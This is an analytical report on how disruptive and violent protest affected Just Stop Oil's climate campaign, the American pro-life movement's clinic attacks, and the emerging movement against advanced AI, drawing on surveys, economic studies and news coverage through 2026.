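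Most of the coverage of Just Stop Oil was about the disruption. The most common subject labels for articles on the group were civil unrest and crime, and only about 14 percent mentioned oil and gas licences, the subject of its demand. The *Daily Mail*, which wrote about the group most, used the word "eco-zealots" in about a third of its articles. Even the more sympathetic *Guardian* stated the demand clearly in only two of 34 articles in June 2023, down from 19 of 27 in April 2022. When Berglund and colleagues questioned 250 people that July, 83 percent had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately.

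The protests may still have helped to put licences in the news. Articles mentioning licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, after a rise in coverage of the group. Berglund and colleagues think this was unlikely to be a coincidence. But the two main parties were also arguing about licences that summer, which would have produced many articles anyway.

More attention did not bring more support. In May 2023, more people supported a ban on new licences than opposed it, but by July opponents outnumbered supporters. Most of the shift came from Conservative voters. By February 2025, supporters were ahead again by about as much as in May 2023.

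Berglund and colleagues attribute the temporary shift to the Conservative government's arguments about energy security, since few people knew that Just Stop Oil wanted the ban. Their explanation is only partly convincing, because the government used the group in those arguments. The energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called the opposition Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". A Conservative voter who heard this could turn against the ban by association without knowing the group's demand. The protests may therefore have done some temporary harm in 2023.

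Concern about climate change stayed high throughout. In a 2023 YouGov survey for Berglund and colleagues, 82 percent agreed that it was an important issue, but only 16 percent viewed Just Stop Oil favourably. Evidently, many people disliked the activists without abandoning the cause. The rise in policy support in Vandeweerdt's experiment also suggests this, since most of the news articles in it were about Just Stop Oil.

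It is harder to tell whether the group damaged the wider climate movement. Nylund, quoted in Anthropocene, found no evidence that extreme tactics reduced support for the movement, but in the French experiment such tactics made people less willing to join it.

### A better-designed comparison from Germany

Brehm and Gruhl (2024), in *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience*, studied 17 widely reported German protests between 2016 and 2020. They used a household survey conducted throughout the year. Whether someone was interviewed just before or just after a protest was close to random, so they could compare similar people interviewed before and after it.

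In the two weeks after a protest, the share of people at least somewhat concerned about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher than in the two weeks before. The rise was 1.62 points after protests by groups that used civil disobedience and 0.98 points after school-strike marches by Fridays for Future, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Concern was still higher about a month later.

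This design is also a before-and-after comparison, but it is less vulnerable to coincidence than the M25 survey. One climate conference cannot explain a pattern across 17 protests, and Brehm and Gruhl adjusted for conferences and elections. When they repeated the analysis with invented protest dates, they found no effect. Concern about crime did rise by 1.1 points after the real protests. This may be chance, because they tested many other concerns, but activists' lawbreaking may also have worried some people.

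The German findings are good evidence that disruption does not necessarily make people less concerned about climate change. They are weaker evidence about Just Stop Oil's methods, because most of the German blockades targeted coal mines and other coal infrastructure, and the study ended before activists began gluing themselves to roads. Brehm and Gruhl also classified protests by organiser, so their confrontational category includes some ordinary demonstrations. They measured concern, which may not translate into support for a particular law.

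The idea that activists should block coal mines instead of commuters is still a guess. Social Change Lab suggests something similar, because its earlier polling on Just Stop Oil's blockades of oil depots showed no negative effect on support for climate policies. But Nylund's British experiment found that the choice of target made no difference.

### Did Just Stop Oil end new oil and gas licences?

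On 27 March 2025, Just Stop Oil announced that it would end its protests the following month. The group said in its statement, which appears in The Canary's *Just Stop Oil* (2025), that its first demand was now government policy. It called itself "one of the most successful civil resistance campaigns in recent history" and claimed to have kept more than 4.4 billion barrels of oil in the ground.

Labour had promised to issue no new exploration licences. Blooloop's *Just Stop Oil end street protests* adds that recent court rulings had stopped several projects, including oil drilling in Surrey and a coal mine in Cumbria. Judges had to decide those cases on legal grounds, so road blockades are unlikely to explain the rulings.

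The protests might have influenced Labour's policy by making licences a bigger political issue. But Labour could also have adopted it for other reasons, such as its existing climate commitments or pressure from moderate groups. Its leaders distanced themselves from the activists, whom Keir Starmer and Rachel Reeves both called "pathetic". Berglund and colleagues conclude that nobody can know whether any party would have taken a different position without the campaign.

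The Conservatives' response is a further reason to doubt that the protests caused the change of policy. They faced the same protests in 2023 and chose to issue more oil and gas licences, citing Just Stop Oil. The change of government in 2024 explains the change of policy better than the protests do. At most, the group helped make licences an issue on which the parties disagreed, and Labour, which agreed with it about new licences, then won the election for many other reasons.

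The victory was also less complete than the group claimed. In October 2026 the government approved a disputed gas field, according to Euronews' *UK gives green light to controversial North Sea gas project* (2026). A ban on new licences does not stop companies from producing oil and gas in areas already licensed. The ban was also not yet law. Enerdata's *The UK moves to legally ban new North Sea oil and gas* (2026) reports that the government introduced a bill to remove the regulator's power to issue new licences in November 2026, more than a year and a half after Just Stop Oil declared success.

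### Did the protests bring harsher laws and sentences?

Parliament passed two major laws against disruptive protest during this period. The Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 created a broad offence of causing a public nuisance, which covers harm including "serious annoyance or serious inconvenience" (Garden Court Chambers, *Six Just Stop Oil protestors found not guilty*). The Public Order Act 2023 added offences such as "locking on", in which protesters attach themselves to objects or one another.

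Just Stop Oil cannot have caused the first of these laws. YouGov was already polling the public about the bill in February 2022, before the group became known, and 63 percent supported making tactics such as road-blocking a crime. The group may have had more influence on the 2023 Act. Ministers cited the group to justify new restrictions, and police used the new powers mainly against its members. But the government was already moving in this direction, so the group probably made the restrictions easier to pass rather than creating the demand for them.

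The link between the protests and the prison sentences is much more direct. In July 2024, a judge sentenced Just Stop Oil co-founder Roger Hallam to five years and four others to four years each for conspiring to disrupt the M25. AEJ UK's *Just Stop Oil stops?* describes these as the longest sentences for nonviolent protest in British history. According to Landmark Chambers' *Alex Goodman KC intervention on behalf of Friends of the Earth*, three of the five had taken part only in a video call to plan the protest.

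Sixteen activists from four cases appealed. The Court of Appeal's *R v Hallam and Others Press Summary* (2025) records that judges cut Hallam's sentence to four years and those of the other M25 organisers to three years or 30 months. They shortened the sentence of one protester who had climbed onto the motorway's gantries by two months and dismissed the other ten appeals. The judges accepted that acting from conscience was relevant to sentencing, but held that a protester who did so could still be highly culpable. The Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2025, according to Climate Case Chart's *R v Hallam and others*.

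Some protesters avoided prison. One court acquitted six of conspiring to cause a public nuisance on the M25. Just Stop Oil (2026) reports that in September 2026 a judge gave suspended sentences to two supporters who had sprayed paint on a historic building in Oxford. Researchers have counted 286 cases of imprisonment across climate and Palestine protests since 2019. *Prison 'used more' for climate, genocide activists* (Montague, 2026) reports a total of 136 years in the 256 cases they could verify, an average of just over six months.

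Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace supported the activists' appeals in court, so they were evidently not worried enough about guilt by association to stay away. The public was less sympathetic. In a 2024 survey, most people welcomed the sentences for Just Stop Oil's members, although in 2023 only 29 percent had thought prison was the right punishment for nonviolent but disruptive protest. The questions were different, but the results suggest that the group's unpopularity made harsh punishment politically easy. There is little sign that the repression backfired.

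Berglund and colleagues argue that it would be unfair to blame protesters for the government's repression of them. That is a reasonable moral judgment, but a movement choosing its tactics still has to weigh the harm that repression does. Repression may also affect other protesters. In *Where Are the Climate Protests?* (Mortimer, 2026), the human rights group Liberty blames the new laws for a "chilling effect" on climate protest. Liberty campaigns against these laws, and protest may have declined for other reasons. But Just Stop Oil announced its retirement 20 days after the Court of Appeal upheld most of the sentences, so fear of prison may explain its decision at least as well as victory does.

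## What did violence against abortion clinics do to the pro-life movement?

Violence against American abortion clinics reduced abortion services near the attacks, but most of the women affected seem to have gone elsewhere for them. The violence also helped pass a federal law that was used mainly against nonviolent protesters, and it forced the largest pro-life groups to keep distancing themselves from killers. The movement won its greatest victory through elections, state laws and court cases, when the Supreme Court in 2022 overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that had made abortion a constitutional right. Nobody has shown whether the violence delayed that victory, hastened it or made no difference.

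The case matters because many people in the movement believed that mass killing was under way. Americans were having about 1.6 million abortions a year in the early 1990s, according to Christianity Today's *Pro-life Movement Struggles for Viability* (1993), and pro-life activists regarded each one as the killing of a child. Political Research Associates, a group critical of the movement, quotes the protest organisation Operation Rescue's slogan in *Profiles on the Right* (2013): "If you believe abortion is murder, act like it's murder." Most activists thought this reasoning justified lobbying, sit-ins or helping pregnant women, but a few thought it justified killing doctors.

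The movement also wanted to change the law in a democracy, which makes it a closer match for AI campaigns than an uprising is. Like the pro-life movement, some AI campaigners believe that an enormous number of lives are at stake.

### Murders, bombings and blockades

The National Abortion Federation, an association of abortion providers, has counted incidents at clinics since 1977. Ms. Magazine's *‘Barrage of Harassment, Intimidation and Violent Attacks’ on Abortion Clinics* (2025) gives its totals up to 2024:

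| Incident | Total |
|---|---:|
| Murders | 11 |
| Attempted murders | 26 |
| Bombings | 42 |
| Arsons | 203 |
| Death threats and threats of harm | 1,652 |
| Blockades | 1,071 |

These figures depend on what clinics report. Providers may not bother to report routine harassment, and according to a statement in the record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2023), some clinics that closed in 2022 could not report at all. The count of murders is much more reliable.

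| Year | Place | People killed |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Pensacola, Florida | David Gunn, a doctor |
| 1994 | Pensacola, Florida | John Britton, a doctor, and his bodyguard |
| 1994 | Brookline, Massachusetts | Two clinic receptionists |
| 1998 | Birmingham, Alabama | A security guard |
| 1998 | Amherst, New York | Barnett Slepian, a doctor |
| 2009 | Wichita, Kansas | George Tiller, a doctor |
| 2015 | Colorado Springs, Colorado | A police officer and two visitors |

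Far more activists took part in blockades than in violence. Randall Terry founded Operation Rescue in 1986, and its members obstructed clinic doors until police removed them. The group drew national attention in Atlanta during the 1988 Democratic convention. In 1991 it blockaded three clinics in Wichita for six weeks. Its director, Keith Tucci, told Christianity Today that participants had to sign a pledge of nonviolence.

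Tucci also claimed 72,000 arrests by 1993, more than twice the 33,914 that the National Abortion Federation counted between 1977 and 2024. By either count, this was one of the larger campaigns of civil disobedience in recent American history. It continued after Gunn's murder in March 1993. That July, Operation Rescue held protests in seven places, and Tucci said three-quarters of the 10,000 participants were there for the first time.

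The mass blockades faded later in the 1990s, and Operation Rescue's network split into two groups. By 2015, activists had mostly stopped blocking clinic doors with their bodies, according to Political Research Associates (2015).

### A law that fell mainly on nonviolent activists

In May 1994 the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act (FACE) made it a federal crime to use force, threats or physical obstruction to stop people from obtaining or providing reproductive health care. Murder, arson and bombing were already crimes, while people who blocked a door had usually faced local charges such as trespass, so the new law mainly burdened blockaders, including those who had promised never to hurt anyone.

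The shootings probably helped the law pass. Christianity Today reported that the bill "gained steam" after Gunn's death. The National Abortion Federation's *NAF 2025 Violence & Disruption Report* says that his murder, and an attempt on Tiller's life five months later, gave Congress a new sense of urgency. But the blockades had also created demand for a law, and Deana Rohlinger's chapter *Abortion, social movements, and mass media* describes the Act as a response to both blockades and violence. Bill Clinton, who supported abortion rights, had also just become president. Congress might have passed a similar law without the murders, but the murders made it harder to oppose.

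Pro-life leaders of every kind condemned the bill. Tucci warned, "When you crush nonviolent people, violent people are waiting in the wings." The timing of the killings is weak evidence that the Act drove anyone to violence. Ten of the 11 came after it, six within five years, but the first came before it, and Paul Hill, who shot Britton and his bodyguard two months after it became law, had been defending the murder of abortion doctors since 1993.

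Activists also faced restrictions from the courts and state legislatures. In 1994 the Supreme Court upheld a 36-foot buffer zone around the entrance to a Florida clinic, and in 2000 it upheld a Colorado law against approaching people near clinics without their consent. The Court later became more protective of protesters, and in 2014 it struck down a 35-foot zone in Massachusetts.

Claims for damages had mixed results. The National Organization for Women and two clinics sued the activist Joseph Scheidler and others in 1986, accusing them of a nationwide conspiracy to close clinics. A jury found for the plaintiffs in 1998, but the Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2003. Rohlinger argues in *Dilemmas, choices, and consequences*, the introduction to the same book, that the long fight also damaged the National Organization for Women's standing with journalists. In a separate case in 1999,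 a jury ordered a hardline group, the American Coalition of Life Activists, and its co-defendants to pay more than $100 million for threatening doctors, though an appeal court later cut the sum.

#### What happened when enforcement weakened

In January 2025 President Donald Trump pardoned 23 activists who had broken the FACE Act by invading or blockading clinics. The Justice Department announced that it would enforce the Act to protect abortion clinics only in "extraordinary circumstances". It has since settled lawsuits by activists it had prosecuted under President Joe Biden. It reached a seven-figure settlement with Paul Vaughn (Parks, 2026, *Trump DOJ reaches settlement with pro-life protester targeted by Biden admin*), who was one of the 23 (Jensen, 2026, *Pro-life activist convicted of blocking abortion clinic receives DOJ settlement*). A month later it settled with Mark Houck, whom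 a jury had acquitted, for more than $1 million (Ertelt, 2026, *Mark Houck Celebrates 7-Figure Settlement After Biden’s Harassment*).

These changes offer a partial test of whether the Act had deterred blockades. The National Abortion Federation counted one blockade in 2024 and six in 2025. Two of the pardoned activists took part in a 2025 blockade in Pennsylvania. Terry helped found a new group, Rescue Resurrection, which blockaded a clinic in Memphis that December.

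The rise suggests that the threat of federal prosecution had deterred some people. But six blockades in a year is far fewer than during the campaigns of 1988 to 1993. Either activists still fear state charges and prosecution under a future administration, or the mass blockades also ended for other reasons, such as exhaustion or a wish to avoid any association with murder.

In the same report, arsons rose from none to four and death threats from 38 to 81, while picketing fell by about half. The Federation links the threats partly to polarised politics and to personal information online, so the threats may have little to do with the Act.

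The pardons also show that a movement can undo some of the repression it suffers if its allies win power. For the pro-life movement, this took more than 30 years and depended on a close alliance with one of the two main parties.

### Did the attacks reduce abortions?

*Aftershocks*, by the economists Jacobson and Royer (2010), provides the best evidence on whether violence achieved its immediate aim. It covers American counties with abortion providers from 1974 to 2000, about 140 of which had at least one serious attack, usually an arson, a bombing or a chemical attack. Jacobson and Royer compared each county before and after its first attack, using counties without an attack at that time to account for national trends.

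| Outcome in the county | Change after an attack |
|---|---|
| Abortion providers, relative to the number of women | 6–9% fewer |
| Abortions, relative to the number of women | 8–9% fewer |
| Births to residents 7 to 11 months later | About 1% more |
| Births to residents after that | No lasting change |

The local declines in providers and abortions lasted for years. But abortions rose in counties within 50 miles, offsetting about two-thirds of the local drop in abortions. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a complete offset.

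The figures on births suggest that abortions elsewhere offset nearly all of the decline in the attacked counties. If a third of the missing abortions had never taken place, and those pregnancies had continued, births in those counties should have stayed roughly 2 percent above normal. Instead they returned to normal after five months. Some women may have taken more care to avoid pregnancy, but most of those who wanted an abortion probably travelled for one.

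The temporary rise amounts to about 6,000 births across all the attacked counties, fewer than the number of abortions performed nationwide every two days in the early 1990s. The attackers did not achieve their goal of ending abortion altogether.

#### Fear as well as damage

Physical damage does not fully explain the local decline in abortions. Abortions fell by similar amounts whether the damage was cheap or expensive to repair, and they fell even in counties with many other providers. The number of medium-sized clinics, those performing 400 to 999 abortions a year, fell the most, by about a third. The number of the largest clinics, which could better afford repairs and guards, hardly fell.

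Murders may have had a much larger effect. Jacobson and Royer estimate that the number of providers outside hospitals fell by about three-quarters in counties with a murder or attempted murder. But they had only three such cases, and they warn against reading much into the result.

Jacobson and Royer's evidence on the ordinary attacks is convincing. Attackers chose places where abortion was common, which would make a simple comparison between counties misleading, but comparing each county with itself over time largely avoids this problem. They also found no increase in local news about abortion before the attacks, which makes it less likely that a surge of local opposition caused both the violence and the decline.

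#### The national effect is unknown

The method cannot detect effects such as a doctor in Oregon giving up abortion work after reading about a murder in Florida. This matters because the number of abortion providers per woman fell nationally by more than 40 percent from its peak, and the researchers Stanley Henshaw and Lawrence Finer suspected that violence, especially the murder of doctors, was a major reason.

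The local effects can account for only a small part of that fall. Jacobson and Royer's figures imply that about half the women in counties with providers lived in counties that had an attack. A local decline of 6 to 9 percent would therefore lower the national figure by 3 to 4 percent, about a tenth of the total decline. Violence could explain much more only if fear spread widely. The rise in abortions in neighbouring counties suggests that it did not spread widely among patients, though doctors may have reacted differently.

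Intimidation without serious violence also seems to have affected providers more than patients. Jacobson and Royer describe a study of 300 women whom protesters had approached outside a Buffalo clinic. Many were upset, but none changed her decision. Another study linked protests and bomb threats to fewer providers but found only weak evidence of fewer abortions. Matt Trewhella, a pro-life activist, told Christianity Today that picketing doctors' homes had made four in Milwaukee give up abortion work.

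### Did the murders turn the public against the cause?

The movement had a poor image before anyone was murdered. Cassidy's *The Right to Life Movement* (1995) quotes a 1992 review of opinion polls by the sociologist James Davison Hunter. Hunter found that the average American tended to see the movement as judgmental, extreme, intolerant, and unconcerned about women and the poor. Even people with similar views on abortion often saw it this way.

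Earlier violence may have contributed to that image, though the murders cannot have created it. Arsonists had been attacking clinics since 1976, and the blockades were well known. Cassidy also cites research finding that television programmes often portrayed pro-life characters as violent picketers, arsonists or bombers. Pro-life writers blamed biased media, and they may have been right that most activists were nothing like these characters. But real attacks made the stereotype easier to believe.

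People could dislike the movement and still accept its moral claim. In a 1993 Gallup poll for the pro-life group Americans United for Life, more than three-quarters of respondents believed that abortion was murder, but a majority also thought it should be a woman's right. Most people therefore already shared the belief that the killers gave as their reason for acting. The movement needed to persuade them about the law, and it is hard to see how shooting doctors could have helped. In the experiment by Feinberg and colleagues, even conservatives became less supportive of activists who merely blocked a clinic's entrance.

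Measuring a murder's effect on opinion requires polls that asked the same questions shortly before and after it, so a single poll from 1993 cannot show whether opinion changed. The polls would also need to ask separately about the movement and about abortion law, since a killing could damage support for one without affecting the other.

The first murder, of Gunn in 1993, may have hurt the movement's reputation, but moderates could still win on other issues in Congress that year, even as the FACE bill advanced. Later that year Congress renewed the ban on federal funding for most abortions, although pro-life legislators had to accept exceptions for rape and incest. A bill to protect abortion rights nationwide failed because some of its supporters refused to compromise.

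### How mainstream groups responded

The murders divided the activists who favoured direct action. After Gunn's death, Scheidler chaired a meeting of militant leaders in Chicago that turned into an argument about violence, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center, another critic of the movement. Those who would not condemn the killing later formed the American Coalition of Life Activists. Hill and more than 30 others signed a statement calling such killings "justifiable homicide".

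Scheidler said that the shootings had hurt the movement's image and that it was better to persuade doctors to change sides. He had himself been beaten by a crowd, and someone had shot out his office windows. Bill Price, who led a pro-life group in Texas, also criticized Operation Rescue. He argued that a movement that showed contempt for the law would attract people who enjoyed breaking it, and that if the movement did not police itself, the government would.

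The National Right to Life Committee, the largest pro-life organisation, had the most to lose from being lumped together with violent activists. After Hill's murders in 1994, its president, Wanda Franz, said that people who justified such killings were "very much on the fringe" of the movement. Rohlinger reports that the Committee launched what it called an "unending" campaign against the idea that pro-lifers were violent. It compared itself to Martin Luther King's organisation and the violent activists to the Black Panthers.

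When Florida executed Hill in 2003, the Committee this time said nothing. His supporters called him a martyr, and abortion-rights leaders presented him as typical of the movement. Rohlinger found that the Committee did not appear in any of more than 100 news stories and editorials about the execution. She interprets this silence as deliberate, because even a condemnation would have reminded readers that Hill and the Committee belonged to the same movement.

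This record clearly shows that the violence harmed moderates, who had to spend time and money on a problem they had not created, but it does not rule out that they also benefited. Rohlinger accepts that radicals can make moderates more appealing to politicians, but she also describes a "tarring effect" in which outrage spreads to everyone in the movement. Chenoweth and Schock cite her research as finding that moderate pro-life groups may gain from other groups' extreme rhetoric but must distance themselves once those groups turn to violence.

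Staggenborg's *The Survival of the Pro-Choice Movement* (1995) suggests why pro-life moderates gained less from their movement's radicals than Haines found civil rights moderates did. Civil rights groups had won wide public sympathy before Black Power emerged. Pro-life groups always had to compete with abortion-rights groups for the moral advantage, and radicals were active alongside them from early on. Contrasting with extremists may help moderates only if the public already considers the movement's cause just.

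#### Did violence change recruitment or donations?

At least one group grew during the year of the first murder. The American Life League, which opposed any compromise on abortion, gained 50,000 members and reached 300,000. But Clinton's election, which had alarmed pro-life supporters a few months before Gunn's death, probably explains the growth better. Groups often recruit more easily when an opponent takes office.

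Haines's analysis of donations would be hard to repeat for this movement. Rohlinger notes that the National Right to Life Committee never reported its budget in the directories she used, and reported its membership only from 1980 to 1990. The membership figures stop three years before the first murder, so they cannot show whether supporters left afterwards or joined because they preferred a peaceful group.

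### Did violence help to end *Roe*?

Local declines in services and the resignations of staff support the view that violence worked by frightening providers. In 2005, a fairly quiet year, 23 percent of abortion facilities reported that at least one employee had left because of violence, harassment or intimidation. But local shortages of clinics did not give the movement a new law or a majority on the Supreme Court.

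A second reading is that violence discredited direct action, while activists who worked through institutions won. Since the 1970s, the movement had been persuading states to require parental consent, waiting periods and stricter rules for clinics, and defending these laws in court. Ronald Reagan put a pro-life position in the Republican platform in 1980. In 1992, before the first murder, the Supreme Court allowed states to restrict abortion as long as they did not impose an "undue burden" on women. The Court later ended *Roe* in a case about a Mississippi law, and Trump had appointed three of the five justices who voted to overturn *Roe*.

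This second reading explains the victory much better, but it does not show that violence held the movement back. The same laws and appointments might have come sooner without the murders, or at the same time. Direct action may also have helped the movement, though through nonviolent protest and the response to it rather than through murder. Wilson's *The Street Politics of Abortion* describes how conservative Christian law schools and legal organisations trained activists for battles in government. One of them, the American Center for Law and Justice, represented clinic protesters before the Supreme Court. Prosecutions and lawsuits against protesters may therefore have given the movement's lawyers experience and a reason to organise.

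The order of events also makes cause hard to establish. Jacobson and Royer cite scholars who think extremist groups grew out of frustration at the failure to overturn *Roe*, and Rohlinger says many activists turned to clinics because Reagan had disappointed them. If so, political failure helped cause the violence. But the violence did not end when the movement won, since the National Abortion Federation's *NAF 2024 Violence & Disruption Report* describes an immediate rise in arsons, burglaries and death threats after the 2022 decision overturning *Roe*.

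With better evidence, researchers could distinguish between some of these explanations. They could learn whether murders frightened providers across the country from records of when individual doctors in states far from any attack stopped performing abortions. They could also check whether legislators became less likely to support pro-life bills after an attack in their own state, much as Jacobson and Royer compared the same counties over time. Private donation records from the 1990s might show whether moderate groups gained or lost supporters after each murder. Even with all this evidence, researchers couldn't tell when *Roe* would have fallen without the violence, because that depended on a few presidential elections and vacancies on the Court.

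## What has confrontation over AI looked like, and what followed?

Most confrontation over AI has been small and nonviolent, such as blockades of company offices and hunger strikes, but in 2026 people also attacked homes and offices. After the best-known attack, peaceful campaigners had to explain to reporters that the suspect had never worked with them. There is no good evidence that the attacks changed policy or public opinion in either direction. Local opponents of data centres, most of whom are not campaigning about the dangers of advanced AI, have probably caused the industry more trouble than the protest groups have.

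### The groups and their tactics

The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023 to campaign for a temporary halt to training the most powerful AI systems. The group organises lawful protests, petitions and lobbying. Holly Elmore leads a separate American organisation, PauseAI US, which also refuses to break the law.

Stop AI grew out of a quarrel over that refusal. Two activists wanted to use illegal civil disobedience, and Elmore "kicked them out", according to Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. The two founded Stop AI in 2024. The group has been hostile to other AI safety campaigners as well as to companies. At one conference, a Stop AI protester jumped on stage and called one of the speakers a murderer, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*.

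ControlAI, also founded in 2023, advertises and lobbies but holds no demonstrations. It has persuaded members of both houses of the British Parliament to sign a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI.

Stop AI's methods make it the radical flank of this movement, but who counts as radical depends on the audience, as Haines's definition implies. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes the writer Anton Leicht, who worries that a popular campaign would risk linking "reasonable AI safety organisations" with "perceived crackpot protesters". Someone with that worry may see even PauseAI's lawful protests as radical.

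Residents who oppose data centres mostly belong to a different movement from PauseAI. Transformer describes their opposition as environmental, and some people in AI safety do not want them as allies. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI, said the two sides struggle to agree on subjects such as data centres' water use. Someone who attacks a politician over a data centre is therefore not strictly part of PauseAI's radical flank, although the public may not make that distinction.

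### From blockades to attacks

| Date | Event | Type of action |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Stop AI protesters block the doors of OpenAI's offices | Disruptive |
| September 2025 | Three people go on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices | Nonviolent |
| November 2025 | OpenAI locks down its San Francisco offices | Alleged threat to kill |
| April 2026 | Someone reportedly shoots at an Indianapolis councilman's home | Armed violence |
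| April 2026 | A fire attack and later gunfire hit the home of OpenAI's chief executive | Alleged attempted murder (fire attack) |
| September 2026 | Vandals damage an AI institute in Montreal | Property destruction |
| November 2026 | Protesters block Anthropic's front doors, and a hunger strike begins outside | Disruptive and nonviolent |

Police arrested three people at the 2025 blockade of OpenAI, including Guido Reichstadter, a founder of Stop AI who also took part in that September's hunger strikes. Michael Trazzi, who fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices, told the publication Transformer that a one-day protest does not put pressure on a company and that activists have to come back every day and be annoying. He saw the attention his protest received as a sign of public support, which is a generous reading because people also pay attention to protests they dislike.

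In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Stop AI's other founder was threatening to go to the company's offices and murder people. Stop AI alleged that he had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. It said it had warned the authorities and AI companies. He disappeared, and Goldman reports that he was still missing the following April. No court had tested the accusations against him by then.

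#### The attacks of April 2026

On 10 April 2026, a fire attack on the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, injured nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan outside OpenAI's headquarters about an hour later, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune. Prosecutors allege he travelled to California to kill Altman, threatened to burn down the headquarters and kill everyone inside, and carried a list of AI executives' names and addresses.

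The man accused of the Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's home faces federal charges of attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm, according to HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman's Home* (2026). In May he pleaded not guilty to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, Rodriguez reported in Newsday. In April, prosecutors were also considering domestic terrorism charges, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Suspect Charged with Attempted Murder in Attack on OpenAI CEO* (2026).

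On 8 July, a judge set the state case's preliminary hearing for 19 August. That hearing decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the defendant's lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. She had earlier called the incident a "property crime, at best". No court had yet ruled on his guilt or motive. If the defence is right about his mental state, the case is weaker evidence of how a movement's ideas lead people to violence.

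Two shootings are even harder to interpret. According to Barr (2026), in *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO*, gunfire struck Altman's home within days of the first attack, but that alone does not show that the shooting was over AI. The motive in Indianapolis seems clearer. Duffy writes in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that after a data center was approved in the councilman's district, someone shot at his home and left a note reading "no data centers".

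#### Montreal and the Anthropic blockade

In September 2026, vandals damaged the offices of Mila, a Quebec AI research institute, and a nearby AI company. The headline *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) suggests that they wrecked the inside, but the police statement describes smashed windows and graffiti on the walls. One slogan called for burning data centres. Police believed about ten people took part. They questioned a 25-year-old woman and released her without conditions, and no known group has a proven link to the damage.

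On 19 November, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, as its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design or train their own successors. Dozens sat or stood in the entrance, and police arrested about four of them, including Reichstadter. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that police planned to release them with tickets and court dates. Police also arrested protesters at the Nasdaq exchange in New York, according to Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026).

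Local coverage led with the arrests, but both Pho and KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) also explained what the protesters wanted, which most British coverage of Just Stop Oil did not do. Two local reports are too few to show that AI protesters can reliably get coverage that explains their demands.

Four days after the blockade, a 22-year-old began a hunger strike outside the same building. On 2 December, the tenth day of his strike, *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) contrasted the movement's talk of catastrophe with its reluctance to take drastic measures.

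### How the attack on Altman's home affected peaceful groups

The main campaign groups condemned the attack within days. The president of the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). PauseAI and Stop AI each said the suspect had never been a member.

But he had used both groups' online forums. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he posted 34 messages on its public server over about two years, had no role in the group and attended no events. Its moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. After the attack they banned him and began deleting his messages, but stopped when they realised investigators might need them.

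Stop AI said that the suspect had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He was told firmly that it would, and he stopped posting several months before the attack. The rule let Stop AI show that it had rejected violence, but if the charges are true, it did not prevent the attack. PauseAI argues that peaceful movements offer frightened people an alternative to acting alone. This is plausible, but one case cannot test it, because nobody can count the people such groups have kept from violence.

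The attack immediately hurt the moderates. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when reporters began asking about it. She told Goldman that people were smearing her group by connecting it with the attack. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said some members were also anxious about the association. Clinic violence hurt the National Right to Life Committee in a similar way, though on a much larger scale.

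Separating from radicals is also difficult. Stop AI said in April that it had removed both founders in 2025 after they made "provocative statements regarding violence". Yet when police arrested Reichstadter in November 2026 at a blockade where Stop AI members were also demonstrating, news reports still called him its co-founder. PauseAI US says it has never worked with Stop AI, but according to Transformer, PauseAI co-organised a protest in 2024 with the man later accused of threatening OpenAI.

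The sociologist Doug McAdam, co-author of the study of antiwar protest and Congress, was more optimistic about the movement's prospects. He told Duffy that it was gaining "visibility and leverage" even as people criticised its fringe. The attack did make the groups more visible. But McAdam spoke within days of it, and no concession to moderates since then can be clearly traced to it.

#### Who got the blame?

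PauseAI complained that a few commentators were using the attack to portray the whole AI safety movement as extremist. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI "panic", accepted that Elmore had never advocated violence but argued that warnings of imminent extinction can radicalise young, anxious people. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, replied that people too easily confuse violent groups with those that want regulation or a pause. He thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of these peaceful groups, and warned that ignoring their concerns could increase resentment.

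Others blame the industry's own rhetoric. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive may make people desperate. The two explanations are compatible. Companies also warn of catastrophe, so a person could come to fear AI without having heard of PauseAI. Anthropic, for example, wrote in the documents for its share sale that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

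GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), an article from a research network on extremism, cites a study that linked fear of technology to support for political violence among American adults. The link does not show that campaigners' warnings cause violence, because people who already accept political violence may also be more fearful, and supporting violence in a survey is very different from committing it.

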